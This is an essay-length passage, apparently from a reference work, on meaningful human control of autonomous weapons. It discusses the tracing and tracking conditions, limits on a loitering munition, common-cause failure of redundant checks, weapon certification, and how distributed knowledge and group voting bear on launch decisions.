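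The phrase "in a position to understand" is also a problem, because a commander with an unread test report on the desk is arguably in a position to understand the software. If that were enough, the army could close the gap by distributing reports. The philosophers' own case requires a stricter reading, based on what people actually believe and feel. Their commanders fail the condition because they overestimate the machine, and their programmers fail it because they don't feel responsible.

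The same pattern occurs outside the military. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe carmakers who know the limits of their partly automated cars but use the terms and conditions to shift all responsibility to drivers. The drivers know that they are responsible but overestimate the car, or their own ability to take over in time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that both kinds of understanding must belong to the same "(group of) persons". This wording may allow a team to satisfy tracing by pooling what its members know, whereas the 2018 definition requires an individual to have both kinds of understanding.

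### Commanders who do not understand, and one who does

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use the tracing condition to reply to Roorda, who trusts commanders to keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures. They agree that legal and social rules help give people control, because those rules settle who is accountable for what. But they object to the assumption that present rules will be enough for any future weapon. A procedure can require a commander to understand the weapon without ensuring that the commander does.

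They support this with a list from Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that humans operate, and whether civilians may be nearby
- whether it can comply with the law in this particular battlespace
- whether the mission may call for closer human supervision
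- whether anyone could deactivate it at once
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well trained its operators are

In the munition's case, the engineer, the test director and the legal reviewer hold much of this knowledge. The philosophers add that people who rely on computers to make decisions may feel less responsible for the results, so a commander could also fail on answerability, regardless of the law.

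To support this reply, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Saxon's judgement and other writers' work on automation, but no study of commanders using such weapons. That is enough to show that nobody should presume commanders understand the weapons, but not that commanders don't understand them. Roorda could answer that he doesn't presume this, since on his account a commander who lacks the necessary knowledge must postpone or cancel the attack. But that rule only helps if commanders can tell when they lack the knowledge, and the commander in the philosophers' case cannot.

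In another of their cases, by contrast, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict but uses it anyway, and gains the military advantage she wanted. They argue that this weapon is under meaningful human control. Tracing is satisfied because she understands both the weapon and her own position. They think tracking is satisfied too, because the weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and to the features of the surroundings that matter to her plan. The attack is unlawful but deliberate, and she is to blame for it. They understand meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

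The verdict on tracing is convincing, but the verdict on tracking has the odd result that commanders can gain control by caring about less. Elsewhere in the article, the philosophers say that current robots probably fail to track because they cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires. Both claims can be true only if the relevant reasons depend on the commander. A conscientious commander who misjudges the weapon then lacks control because it does not respond to her wish to spare civilians, while a ruthless commander who sends the same weapon over the same town has control because she has no such wish.

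### Whose reasons, and what kind

Writers still use the two conditions. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) restates them in an analysis of how people work with swarms of machines in crisis management. But much of the later debate is about what "reasons" means in the tracking condition.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on the system's behaviour. Near reasons are simple and usually immediate, such as a driver's intention to brake. Distant reasons are more complex, and range from plans, such as getting home safely, to a society's norms. They use the scale to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla Model S hit a lorry that its sensors had not recognised. The car was driving itself, and its driver was meant to supervise it. It responded well to his near reasons, because it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, and it let him leave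 the controls alone. But it was not designed to detect that he had stopped supervising it and slow down, so it failed to respond to his more distant aim of arriving alive.

The munition can also respond to one person's reason and not another's. The operator wants to launch now, the commander wants to blind the enemy's air defences before a raid, and the state wants to spare civilians. If the commander cancels the raid and nobody tells the operator, a munition that launches on command and destroys a radar has responded to the operator's near reason but not to the commander's more distant one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think several people can have meaningful control of one system at once, and even a company, a society or a state can have it.

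Distant reasons are hard to build into a machine. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which is about software agents, such as one that handles a researcher's correspondence. Human subordinates learn their superiors' plans and values through training and conversation, and a superior can ask them whether they see why something matters. None of this works reliably with software, so people have to spell the reasons out beforehand. Likewise, a commander has to spell out much more for a munition than for an infantry patrol.

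In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) identifies a different ambiguity, between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Both near and distant reasons can be of either kind. Suppose the commander believes the square has no civilians in it, but refugees have just stopped beside one of the radars. The munition should strike that radar if it is meant to track the commander's motivating reasons, but it should probably hold fire if it is meant to track normative reasons.

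Earlier writers mostly took tracking to concern motivating reasons or intentions. Veluwenkamp argues that this cannot be right if theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are to support the tracking condition. Drug addicts have motivating reasons for taking a drug, a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If tracking concerns good reasons, the commander with the unlawful weapon no longer satisfies the condition, and the odd result about the ruthless commander no longer follows.

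But the change creates a new difficulty, which Veluwenkamp sets out as an argument:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. According to its supporters, tracking plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the ones in control.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, so that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone else, tracking cannot play this part.
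4. So the account conflicts with moral theories on which all reasons are agent-neutral, such as classical utilitarianism.

On such a theory, the refugees' safety is as much the engineer's reason as the commander's, so we can't tell whose control a munition is under from the fact that it responds to that reason. Veluwenkamp sees three options for supporters. They could reject those moral theories, return to motivating reasons and look for support elsewhere, or let tracing alone determine who is responsible. He finds the last option most plausible.

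Premise 3 is less threatening in an army than in general ethics, because military roles come with specific duties. The commander, not the engineer, has the duty to call off this strike. But there is another reason to agree with Veluwenkamp's preference. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, if tracking is satisfied, an engineer who developed some of the software or a policymaker who regulated its use might count as exercising control and as partly responsible. An official who once banned strikes near schools could then share control of every munition that complies with the ban, including munitions the official has never heard of. It seems better to say that the official helped to limit those munitions. If so, tracking shows whether people's contributions work together in the weapon's behaviour, and tracing shows whether anybody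 is in charge of the result.

### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that tracking only good reasons can go too far. A car that did so might refuse to take a gambler to the casino, and it is not clear that it should. Weapons raise a different worry, because a munition that refused to carry out an unlawful strike would protect civilians by overriding the person who launched it, which seems at odds with keeping that person in control.

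Kozlovski's main objection is that the relevant reasons often fail to single out a best option, which leaves a system with no best option to track. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career may be better than the other, and they are not exactly equal either. His military example is an officer who must decide whether to negotiate with or punish mutineers who are protesting unpaid wages or poor conditions. The officer has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to calculate the answer by giving every consideration a number, since no common unit exists.

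He thinks the proximity scale has the same defect, because it seems to need a number for every reason. This is partly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the relative position of reasons matters. Their scale also measures how closely a reason bears on behaviour, not how much it weighs. His criticism applies better to the simple rule they suggest for cars, under which the car follows a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. That rule settles every conflict in advance, even when the reasons themselves do not determine which should prevail.

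The munition could easily meet a case of this kind. Suppose a radar is next to an inhabited farmhouse. The commander has to compare a military advantage with a risk to a family, and reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to strike. There may then be no fact about which choice the munition ought to track. According to Kozlovski, tracing also becomes harder. If software makes the choice, the person who answers for it has to explain why it struck when it could have waited. Giving a reason to strike isn't enough, since there were also reasons to wait. He does accept that showing the decision did not rest on clearly bad reasons may be enough for deciding whom to blame.

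Commanders have always had to make and answer for choices that reasons do not settle, and nobody concludes that they lack control of those choices. So Kozlovski's objection does not show that the two conditions are impossible to satisfy, but it does show that somebody has to decide beforehand what the munition should do near farmhouses, or else keep it away from them. Otherwise the software will do one thing or the other without any human having made the choice.

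### Whether tracking asks too much

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people have meaningful control of many things that do not track their moral reasons. One example is his office thermostat, which he sets to 72°F. If a colleague whose medical condition makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to visit, Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat does not respond to that reason. If he forgets to change the setting, he has failed his colleague, but he has not lost control of the thermostat. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air is grossly negligent but still controls the gun. Wood adds that under international law, weapons are not expected to make decisions and so do not have to track reasons.

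The gun example is weaker than it looks, because Wood himself says that the shooter lacks meaningful control over where each bullet lands, which is what most people want somebody to control in an attack. His point about the law is a fair reply to the philosophers' remark that robots cannot follow legal reasoning. But the tracking condition applies to the whole system, including its human operators, so the munition does not have to understand a ceasefire if the operator does and can still abort the attack.

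Wood's own proposal is fairly close to theirs. Like Roorda, he wants people to keep a weapon away from anything it cannot tell from its targets. If an anti-tank weapon mistakes heavy farm machinery for tanks, they could use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of solution when they suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if planners give automated vehicles their own lanes. In both cases, people make up for what the machine cannot recognise by controlling what it will encounter. But the person who chooses the area and the hour has to know that the weapon makes this mistake. If only the engineer knows, that person may send the weapon over a field at harvest time.

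## Whether limits on the weapon add up

Keeping an anti-tank weapon away from fields at harvest time limits what it can do, even if its software mistakes combine harvesters for tanks. The people who share control of a loitering munition likewise limit its target type, area and duration, and its operator can abort the attack. The test director can add another limit by refusing to pass the munition until its error rate falls below a threshold. Designers or commanders can also cap the number of strikes, although a munition with one built-in warhead can strike only once.

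Armed forces have long relied on such limits. In SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC sort them into three groups:

- Limits on the weapon: People set the target types, the place, the time and the conditions for an attack. Some weapons also shut down or destroy themselves if they end up in a situation their programming does not allow.
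- Limits on the surroundings: Troops fence off a minefield, for example, or warn civilian aircraft by radio to stay away from an air-defence system.
- Supervision: Someone watches the weapon and can intervene.

Putting a limit in place does not guarantee that it works. Nobody can supervise a landmine once it is in the ground, so armies relied on fences and warning signs. According to SIPRI, these were ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians, and in 1997 a treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines.

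### How limits narrow what a weapon can do

A strike can happen only if it falls within every limit that works. Write T for strikes on vehicles that the software takes for mobile radars, A for strikes inside the permitted area and D for strikes within the permitted time. The munition can carry out only the strikes in

T ∩ A ∩ D,

which are those that belong to all three sets. Another limit can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. This is the main reason for thinking that limits add up.

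Some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles would pass through the square during an hour's search, and the software takes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a military radar. With no other limits, the munition would make one such mistake per flight on average, if it found no real radar first. Now add three limits:

1. The commander shrinks the area, so that only 200 of the vehicles come within reach.
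2. The commander also shortens the search, and only 50 of those 200 are there at the time.
3. The operator recognises half of the software's mistakes in time to abort.

The expected number of mistaken strikes per flight is now 50 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 0.025, or about one in every 40 flights. Each limit has reduced the risk that remained after the earlier ones.

Multiplying like this is valid only if each rate is correct for the vehicles that are left. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that the software errs at random, or that one vehicle in 1,000 is a weather-radar truck, which the software always misidentifies. Suppose the commander chooses bare high ground because few lorries go there. Meteorologists may choose the same ground because nothing blocks their radar. If their truck is among the 50 remaining vehicles, the risk of a mistaken strike is about one in two, even though the commander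 has excluded 95 percent of the traffic.

A cap on the number of strikes limits how often a weapon can repeat a mistake, though it doesn't make the first strike any more likely to be right. If a weapon with twelve warheads mistook weather-radar trucks for targets, it could destroy a whole convoy of them, but a cap of one strike would spare all but one truck.

All these limits also exclude some real radars, so a commander who needs to find one has a reason to loosen them. The calculation holds only as long as the commander keeps the limits unchanged.

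### Four checks on the same error

Shrinking the area reduces the number of civilian vehicles the munition meets. Other contributions are separate chances to catch the same mistake. Suppose the munition would otherwise strike a vehicle that it must not strike. Four checks could prevent this:

- The software, thanks to its training data, recognises that the vehicle is not a target.
- The test team has already found the weakness and had it corrected.
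- The briefing warns the commander, who keeps the munition away from such vehicles.
- The operator recognises the vehicle and aborts.

Let each check miss 10 percent of wrongful strikes. This number and the ones that follow are illustrative, not measurements of any weapon. If the checks are independent, so that the failure of one makes the failure of the others no more likely, all four miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

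or 1 wrongful strike in 10,000.

But the checks may fail for the same reason. If nobody thought of weather-radar trucks, the training data, the tests and the briefing all leave them out, and the operator doesn't know to look for them. Suppose a shared cause like this defeats all four checks in 5 percent of cases. Each check still misses 10 percent overall, so its miss rate q in the other 95 percent of cases must satisfy

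0.10 = 0.05 + 0.95q,

which gives a q of about 0.053. If the checks are independent in those other cases, the rate at which all four miss is

0.05 + 0.95q⁴ ≈ 0.050007,

or about 1 in 20. This is 500 times worse than 1 in 10,000, although no single check has become any worse.

| Cases in which a shared cause defeats all four checks | Wrongful strikes that all four miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
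| 0.1 percent | About 1 in 900 |
| 1 percent | About 1 in 100 |
| 5 percent | About 1 in 20 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 10, the same as one check alone |

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a fifth check with the same blind spot would achieve practically nothing. But suppose the fifth check is a patrol that looks for civilians in the square and moves the munition's search elsewhere if it finds any. The patrol can do this without knowing what the software confuses with what. Even if it also misses 10 percent of cases, independently of the other checks, it reduces the joint miss rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200.

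An inspector who tested the four checks separately would find that each missed 10 percent of cases, whether or not they shared a blind spot. To detect a shared blind spot, the inspector would have to test several checks on the same cases. Out of 1,000 wrongful strikes, two independent checks would both miss about 10, while two checks with the shared cause would both miss about 53. The test would reveal this difference only if it included the kind of vehicle that everyone else forgot.

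### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* defines it as multiple failures due to a shared cause, and warns that it can undo the benefit of redundancy, or having several components that can do the same job. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart in flight, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The designers had provided three so that the crew could still steer if one or two failed.

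The nuclear industry pioneered the study of such failures, beginning with a reactor safety study in 1975. Engineers commonly estimate the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, which they call β. In the four-check example, β is one half, because 5 of the 10 percentage points in each check's failure rate come from the shared cause. So if one check misses a wrongful strike, the chance that the other three also miss it is about 1 in 2, compared with 1 in 1,000 if the checks were independent.

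This affects how people should react when they discover a fault. When the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, assesses a deficiency in one component, it also adjusts the estimated probability that the deficiency has affected the component's backups. In its experience, this possibility often accounts for a substantial part of the risk. Likewise, an army that learns its test team overlooked weather radars should suspect that the training data and the briefing omit them too. But it would struggle to estimate β, because engineers often lack the operating data needed to estimate common-cause failures in software.

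Extra checks can also change how people behave. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could increase the danger. He gave three reasons, which apply to weapons as well:

- Common-mode error: One cause can defeat several safeguards, as in the four-check example.
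- Social shirking: People make less effort because they expect others to catch the problem. An operator may watch less carefully because lawyers and testers have already approved the munition.
- Overcompensation: People take more risks because they feel safer. A commander may send the munition closer to a town because the operator can abort.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. The simulation shows that such effects can arise from plausible assumptions, but not how often they occur among real guards or soldiers. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn reported some evidence of such effects at American nuclear plants, partly from interviews with guards. He also pointed out that Sagan's arguments show that the number of guards needs careful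 thought, but don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding more. The same applies to checks on weapons. Armed forces should keep adding checks that fail for different reasons and don't tempt anyone to relax.

Giving people different things to watch can make checks more independent. SIPRI cites the roboticists Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who found that one operator cannot effectively monitor a system's critical functions, its surroundings and its technical condition all at once. Their formula is one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer, so a munition with a single warhead needs three people. They add that having too many people makes coordination inefficient and exposes operators to unnecessary risk.

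### Cummings's case for certification

Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics who used to fly fighters for the US Navy, expects more from decisions made in advance than from supervision during an attack. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People make poor decisions in the last moments before an attack. Even someone paying full attention needs about half a second to react, and under time pressure people overlook relevant information.
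2. The most meaningful control therefore consists in deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.
3. A senior decision-maker should certify that the target is legitimate and on what conditions.
4. The weapon also needs a certificate. Rigorous tests must show that it identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than humans would in similar circumstances.

Cummings thinks Tomahawk cruise missiles already meet this standard against buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she thought that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets did not. As an example, she cited image software that could identify a school bus or a fire engine in a normal position but not when it was lying on its side, as vehicles on a battlefield often are. She argues that if such a weapon one day proved clearly better than humans, armed forces would be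 obliged to use it.

To illustrate human error, she describes how two American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters. A controller on a surveillance aircraft had allowed the helicopters into the area, but a colleague on the same aircraft who was in contact with the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. The case only partly supports her argument, because better communication might have saved the helicopters even though the pilots had little time.

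Advance approval can also fail. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings attributes the mistake partly to faulty maps and partly to a review process that did not catch the error. If the reviewers relied on maps with the same error, adding more reviewers who used those maps would not have stopped the strike. Cummings accepts that people make mistakes at this stage, but argues that it is at least clear who is accountable.

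Her own article states the main objection to certifying weapons: "Engineers do not know how to test these systems for possible errors". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that software which keeps learning also keeps changing its behaviour, so nobody can test it exhaustively. Even software that has stopped learning needs a great many tests. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 trials without an error (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So it takes about 3,000 flawless trials to be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower than that. The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so trials without weather-radar trucks can't show how the software handles such trucks, however many trials are run.

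Cummings reasonably replies that nobody has to issue a certificate. If engineers cannot test a weapon for use among civilian traffic, it should not be certified for that use, though it might still be certified for attacking ships in an area closed to other vessels. This makes certification a strict limit, provided that armed forces accept a refusal. But as Firlej and Taeihagh read the American rules of 2012, senior officials could waive both the testing requirements and the requirement for a human override in cases of "urgent military operational need". Although the legal review would remain, a single decision made under pressure could remove two of the other checks.

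Certification also cannot replace control over each use, because someone has to keep the weapon within the conditions on its certificate. And requiring that a weapon be better than humans on average does not account for mistakes with a shared cause. A hundred munitions with the same software will all mistake the same truck for a radar, whereas a hundred pilots will make different mistakes. Even if the munitions make fewer mistakes overall, a flaw the certifiers missed may cause many wrongful strikes before anyone discovers it.

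### Kwik's account of the deployer

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, concentrates on the person who decides to use the weapon, whom he calls the Deployer. This is usually the officer who chooses which weapon to assign to a target. Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, collected what states, organisations and scholars had said between 2013 and 2021 about the requirements of human control. He then arranged the common elements in the order in which the Deployer would need them:

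1. Awareness: The Deployer learns how the weapon works, what the surroundings are like and how the weapon will react to them, including to enemy countermeasures.
2. Weaponeering: The Deployer decides whether to use this weapon at all. Kwik considers this the most powerful form of control.
3. Context control: The Deployer restricts the weapon's settings, the area, the time or the surroundings. An operator may also keep a link to the weapon in order to intervene.
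4. Prediction: Awareness and context control together allow the Deployer to foresee the effects.
5. Accountability: The Deployer could foresee the effects and chose both the weapon and the limits, so it is fair to hold the Deployer to account.

After the attack, staff assess the results, and what they learn informs the next decision.

Limits have a special role in this scheme because a Deployer who understands a weapon poorly can compensate by imposing much tighter context control, an idea Kwik takes from Roorda.

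The same difficulty arises as for Roorda, since people need some understanding to choose the right limits. The commander who moved the search to high ground was trying to be careful, but the move made the munition more likely to meet the one vehicle its software would always mistake for a target. In a published review of Kwik's article, a referee who thought it excellent raised a related worry, suggesting that its account of awareness might underestimate how far artificial intelligence is a "black box".

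Kwik could reply that some limits work whatever the software's weakness is. If a patrol has confirmed that there are no civilians in the square and troops have closed the roads, it hardly matters which civilian vehicles the software would confuse with a radar. A Deployer who cannot find adequate limits can also reject the weapon. This reply answers the objection for deserts, the open sea and other places that people can keep empty. It is less convincing for a square with a town in it, where the commander has to choose which risks to accept and needs to know what the software gets wrong.

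Two features of Kwik's account limit what it can show about distributed control. It begins with the military operation and leaves out design, testing and acquisition. Kwik acknowledges that people exercise important judgement in those phases, and that the Deployer can adjust only the settings that designers have provided. But in his scheme, much as in Roorda's, the engineer and the test director matter mainly because they help the Deployer to decide. Kwik also built the framework from points on which his sources mostly agreed, and gave every source equal weight. The result is a useful list of what people have asked for, but their agreement does not show that meeting every item would be enough. He left open whether an operator must keep a link to the weapon, a point on which the sources openly disagreed.

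### Low risk without direction

A munition is out of control if it keeps searching for targets after a ceasefire because the enemy has jammed its abort link, even if it harms nobody. So is a faulty munition that responds to no commands over an empty stretch of ocean closed to shipping. The limits keep the risk to civilians close to zero, but nobody is directing the munition.

How much limits on the weapon matter depends on why one wants human control. SIPRI distinguishes results-driven reasons, which concern the consequences of using a weapon, from process-driven reasons, which concern the human part in the decision to use force. Limits serve the results-driven reasons directly. They also satisfy some process-driven concerns, but a strict process-driven view requires a human to reason about every use of force. That would rule out autonomous weapons at least wherever people or their property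 are in danger. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, likewise give the human three roles. Acting as a fail-safe is only one of them, and the other two still apply when the risk is low.

Someone can accept limits on a weapon as a safeguard without accepting them as a substitute for a person. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that even unpredictable, self-learning weapons may be morally acceptable under some restricted conditions. But it also calls for a ban on weapons that leave humans "out of the loop", and accepts some weapons that a human can supervise and override.

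Setting limits can still be part of directing a weapon. If the only vehicles in the munition's square are three enemy radars, and the commander wants any one of them destroyed, it makes little difference that the software chooses which one. The commander has deliberately left open only outcomes they would accept. But if a busy road crosses the square, the munition may strike a vehicle the commander would never have agreed to attack.

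## Whether partial understanding adds up

To keep the munition from hitting vehicles that the commander would never agree to attack, somebody has to know which vehicles the software mistakes for radars and whether any of them are in the square. Often nobody knows both. Suppose the test director has found that the software mistakes tractors with tall masts for radar vehicles. The commander has not heard of this but knows that it is harvest week, when farmers drive such tractors around the square all day. The software's weakness alone does not rule out a launch, since the army could use the munition in winter, and neither does harvest week, since the software might recognise tractors. The two facts together do rule it out, but the commander launches because nobody has combined them.

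### Three ways for a group to know something

Did the army know that it should not launch? Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, gives more than one answer. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguished several states of group knowledge while studying networks of computers. Write Kᵢφ for "person i knows φ". For a group of n people, three of these states are:

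- Everyone knows φ: K₁φ ∧ K₂φ ∧ … ∧ Kₙφ.
- Someone knows φ: K₁φ ∨ K₂φ ∨ … ∨ Kₙφ.
- The group has distributed knowledge of φ: a person who knew everything that the members know would know φ, even if no member does.

If everyone in a group knows something, then someone does, and if someone does, the group has distributed knowledge of it. Neither implication holds in reverse. In Halpern and Moses's example, one member knows ψ and another knows that ψ implies φ. The harvest week case has the same structure: the commander knows that it is harvest week (ψ), and the test director knows that if it is harvest week, launching is wrong (ψ implies φ). Their combined knowledge implies that launching is wrong (φ), but neither of them knows it.

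The following table shows which situations each person has to reckon with.

| Situation | Possible, as far as the test director knows? | Possible, as far as the commander knows? | Possible, given what both know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software confuses tractors, harvest week | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software confuses tractors, no harvest | Yes | No | No |
| Software recognises tractors, harvest week | No | Yes | No |
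| Software recognises tractors, no harvest | No | No | No |

Launching is wrong only in the top row. Each of them has to allow for one other situation, in which launching would be fine.

Distributed knowledge is still better than none, because the contributors can discover a danger by combining what they know. In the tractor case, one telephone call would be enough. Nobody had thought of weather-radar trucks, so that danger did not follow from anything anyone knew, and the contributors could have talked for a week without discovering it.

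But until somebody makes that call, the distributed knowledge has no effect on the launch. Halpern and Moses point out that members of a network can act only on their own information. They describe programs in a deadlock, each waiting for another to finish. The facts that reveal the deadlock are spread over the network, and a detection program has to collect them before any one machine has enough information to identify it. In the harvest-week case, nobody has the job of collecting the scattered facts.

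### Sharing what the members know

In *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) explain that it is better to think of distributed knowledge as what an outsider would know if they somehow had access to everything each member knows. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) describes it as the knowledge that would emerge if the members could communicate, which makes it sound closer to actual knowledge than it is. For example, the outsider can know that "it is harvest week and the test director does not know it", and the group then has distributed knowledge of this. But no conversation could bring the test director to know it, because the statement would become false once the test director learned that it was harvest week. Ågotnes and Wáng therefore treat the sharing of information as a separate event, which they call resolving the group's knowledge.

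The result of such an event depends on who takes part and when. Suppose the test director and the commander never meet, but each meets the legal reviewer. If the reviewer meets the test director first and then the commander, the commander can learn about the tractors. If the order is reversed, the test director ends up with both facts and the commander still has only one. In Ågotnes and Wáng's logic, too, two overlapping meetings are not generally equivalent to one meeting of everybody.

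Weapons are tested before they are used, so testers can usually pass on what they learn in time. But they may discover the problem with tractors only after a software update, long after the reviewer has briefed the commander. There may be no plan for getting the new information to the commander.

### Three officers who would all refuse

Members of a group can share everything they know and still combine their judgements into a decision badly. Suppose the rules permit a launch only if the target class is valid, the system is reliable and the expected harm is acceptable. Three officers consider these conditions, and each rejects a different one.

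| | Valid target class? | Reliable system? | Acceptable expected harm? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal officer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test officer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Intelligence officer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |

If the officers vote on each condition and let the results determine the decision, they launch, even though every one of them would vote against the launch itself.

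This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that it also arises outside courts. In one of their examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise so that their company can buy a safety device. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work and whether they can bear the loss, and their answers follow the same pattern as the officers'.

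Nor is majority voting alone to blame. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet all of the following demands:

- It accepts any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- It gives no member's judgement special weight.
- It treats every proposition in the same way.
- It always produces group judgements that are complete, are consistent and include whatever follows from them.

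A group therefore has to give something up. It can try to bring its members' views closer through discussion, put one person in charge, give the premises priority over the conclusion, or endorse only what nearly everyone accepts and leave other questions open. According to List and Pettit, a group that required that much agreement would usually be unable to get anything done. This matters less when the decision is whether to launch, because holding fire is often an acceptable default, though not when a raid depends on destroying the radars.

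Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose each officer judges each condition correctly nine times in ten, and their errors are independent.

| Procedure | Chance of launching when exactly one condition fails | Chance of refusing when all three are met |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each condition | 2.6 percent | 8 percent |
| Majority vote on the launch | 1.9 percent | 18 percent |
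| All three officers must favour the launch | 0.05 percent | 61 percent |

Voting on each condition is defensible. It leads to somewhat more wrongful launches than voting on the launch itself, but it blocks far fewer justified ones, because two officers can correct a third's mistake on each condition.

But the calculation assumes that the officers judge every question equally well. In the launch example, the other two outvote each officer on that officer's own speciality. If only the test officer has watched the software confuse tractors with radars, a 2–1 vote against that officer on reliability ignores the only relevant evidence the group has. It would be better to let each specialist veto the launch.

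Even a veto would not reliably prevent the harvest-week launch. The test officer might call the system reliable because it encounters few tractors with masts over a whole year. The intelligence officer might accept the expected harm, assuming that a reliable system ignores tractors. All three could then approve the launch, each for a sensible reason. To notice the danger, somebody has to ask whether the system is reliable *in this square this week*, which neither officer's speciality covers.

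### Whether a team can satisfy the tracing condition

The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands both the weapon and their own answerability for it. If the knowledge needed to use a weapon safely is usually spread among several people, perhaps a team should be able to satisfy the condition together.

The literature is inconsistent on whether one person must have the required understanding or several people can share it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin their definition with "one or more relevant human persons" but then narrow it to a single individual. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) and Baum and colleagues keep the one-person requirement, though Baum and colleagues find it demanding for software agents in ways the first formulations did not anticipate. *Meaningful human control* (2021) requires understanding from "at least one relevant human agent" but then refers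 to "this relevant person or persons". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* refers to "relevant humans" and describes control over drone swarms as necessarily distributed.

One of the two main reasons to relax the condition is that modern organisations act on pooled expertise. An airline pilot, for example, relies on other people's checks. Probably nobody understands every part of an airliner, or of the munition, from its training data to its warhead. If tracing required one person to understand every part, many machines that people seem to control well enough would fail the condition.

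The other reason is the phrase "in the position to understand". A commander who can phone the test director and get a clear answer within minutes is more plausibly in that position than the commander who has the report but hasn't read it.

But pooling can make the condition too easy to satisfy. The programmers and commanders in the philosophers' example would pass as a team, although the condition was meant to expose the gap between them. A group's distributed knowledge, which is whatever follows from its members' combined knowledge, also never shrinks when people join. If distributed knowledge were enough, an army could satisfy tracing by counting more people as members of the team, and a large organisation whose departments never spoke to each other would pass more easily than a small crew in constant contact.

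A further objection is that nobody in such a team both understands the whole situation and can stop the attack. In harvest week, nobody understands the whole situation. Even if the legal reviewer put the two facts together, the reviewer could not stop the attack without reaching the commander. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The reviewer's knowledge would not be part of such a loop if it could not reach the commander.

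The objections show that distributed knowledge is not enough, but they do not show that one person must understand the whole system. The pilot's case supports a more modest requirement, that one person who can stop the attack must know the practical implications of what colleagues know, even if only the colleagues know the reasons behind them. The commander does not need to know why the software confuses a mast with an antenna, but does need to know that the munition must stay away from working tractors.

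Government experts at the United Nations came close to this in 2018. They wrote that the operator should know the weapon's characteristics and be "assured that they are appropriate to the environment" (quoted in Devitt, 2021, *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Such an operator would have both halves of the harvest-week puzzle, but could rely on others for the assurance.

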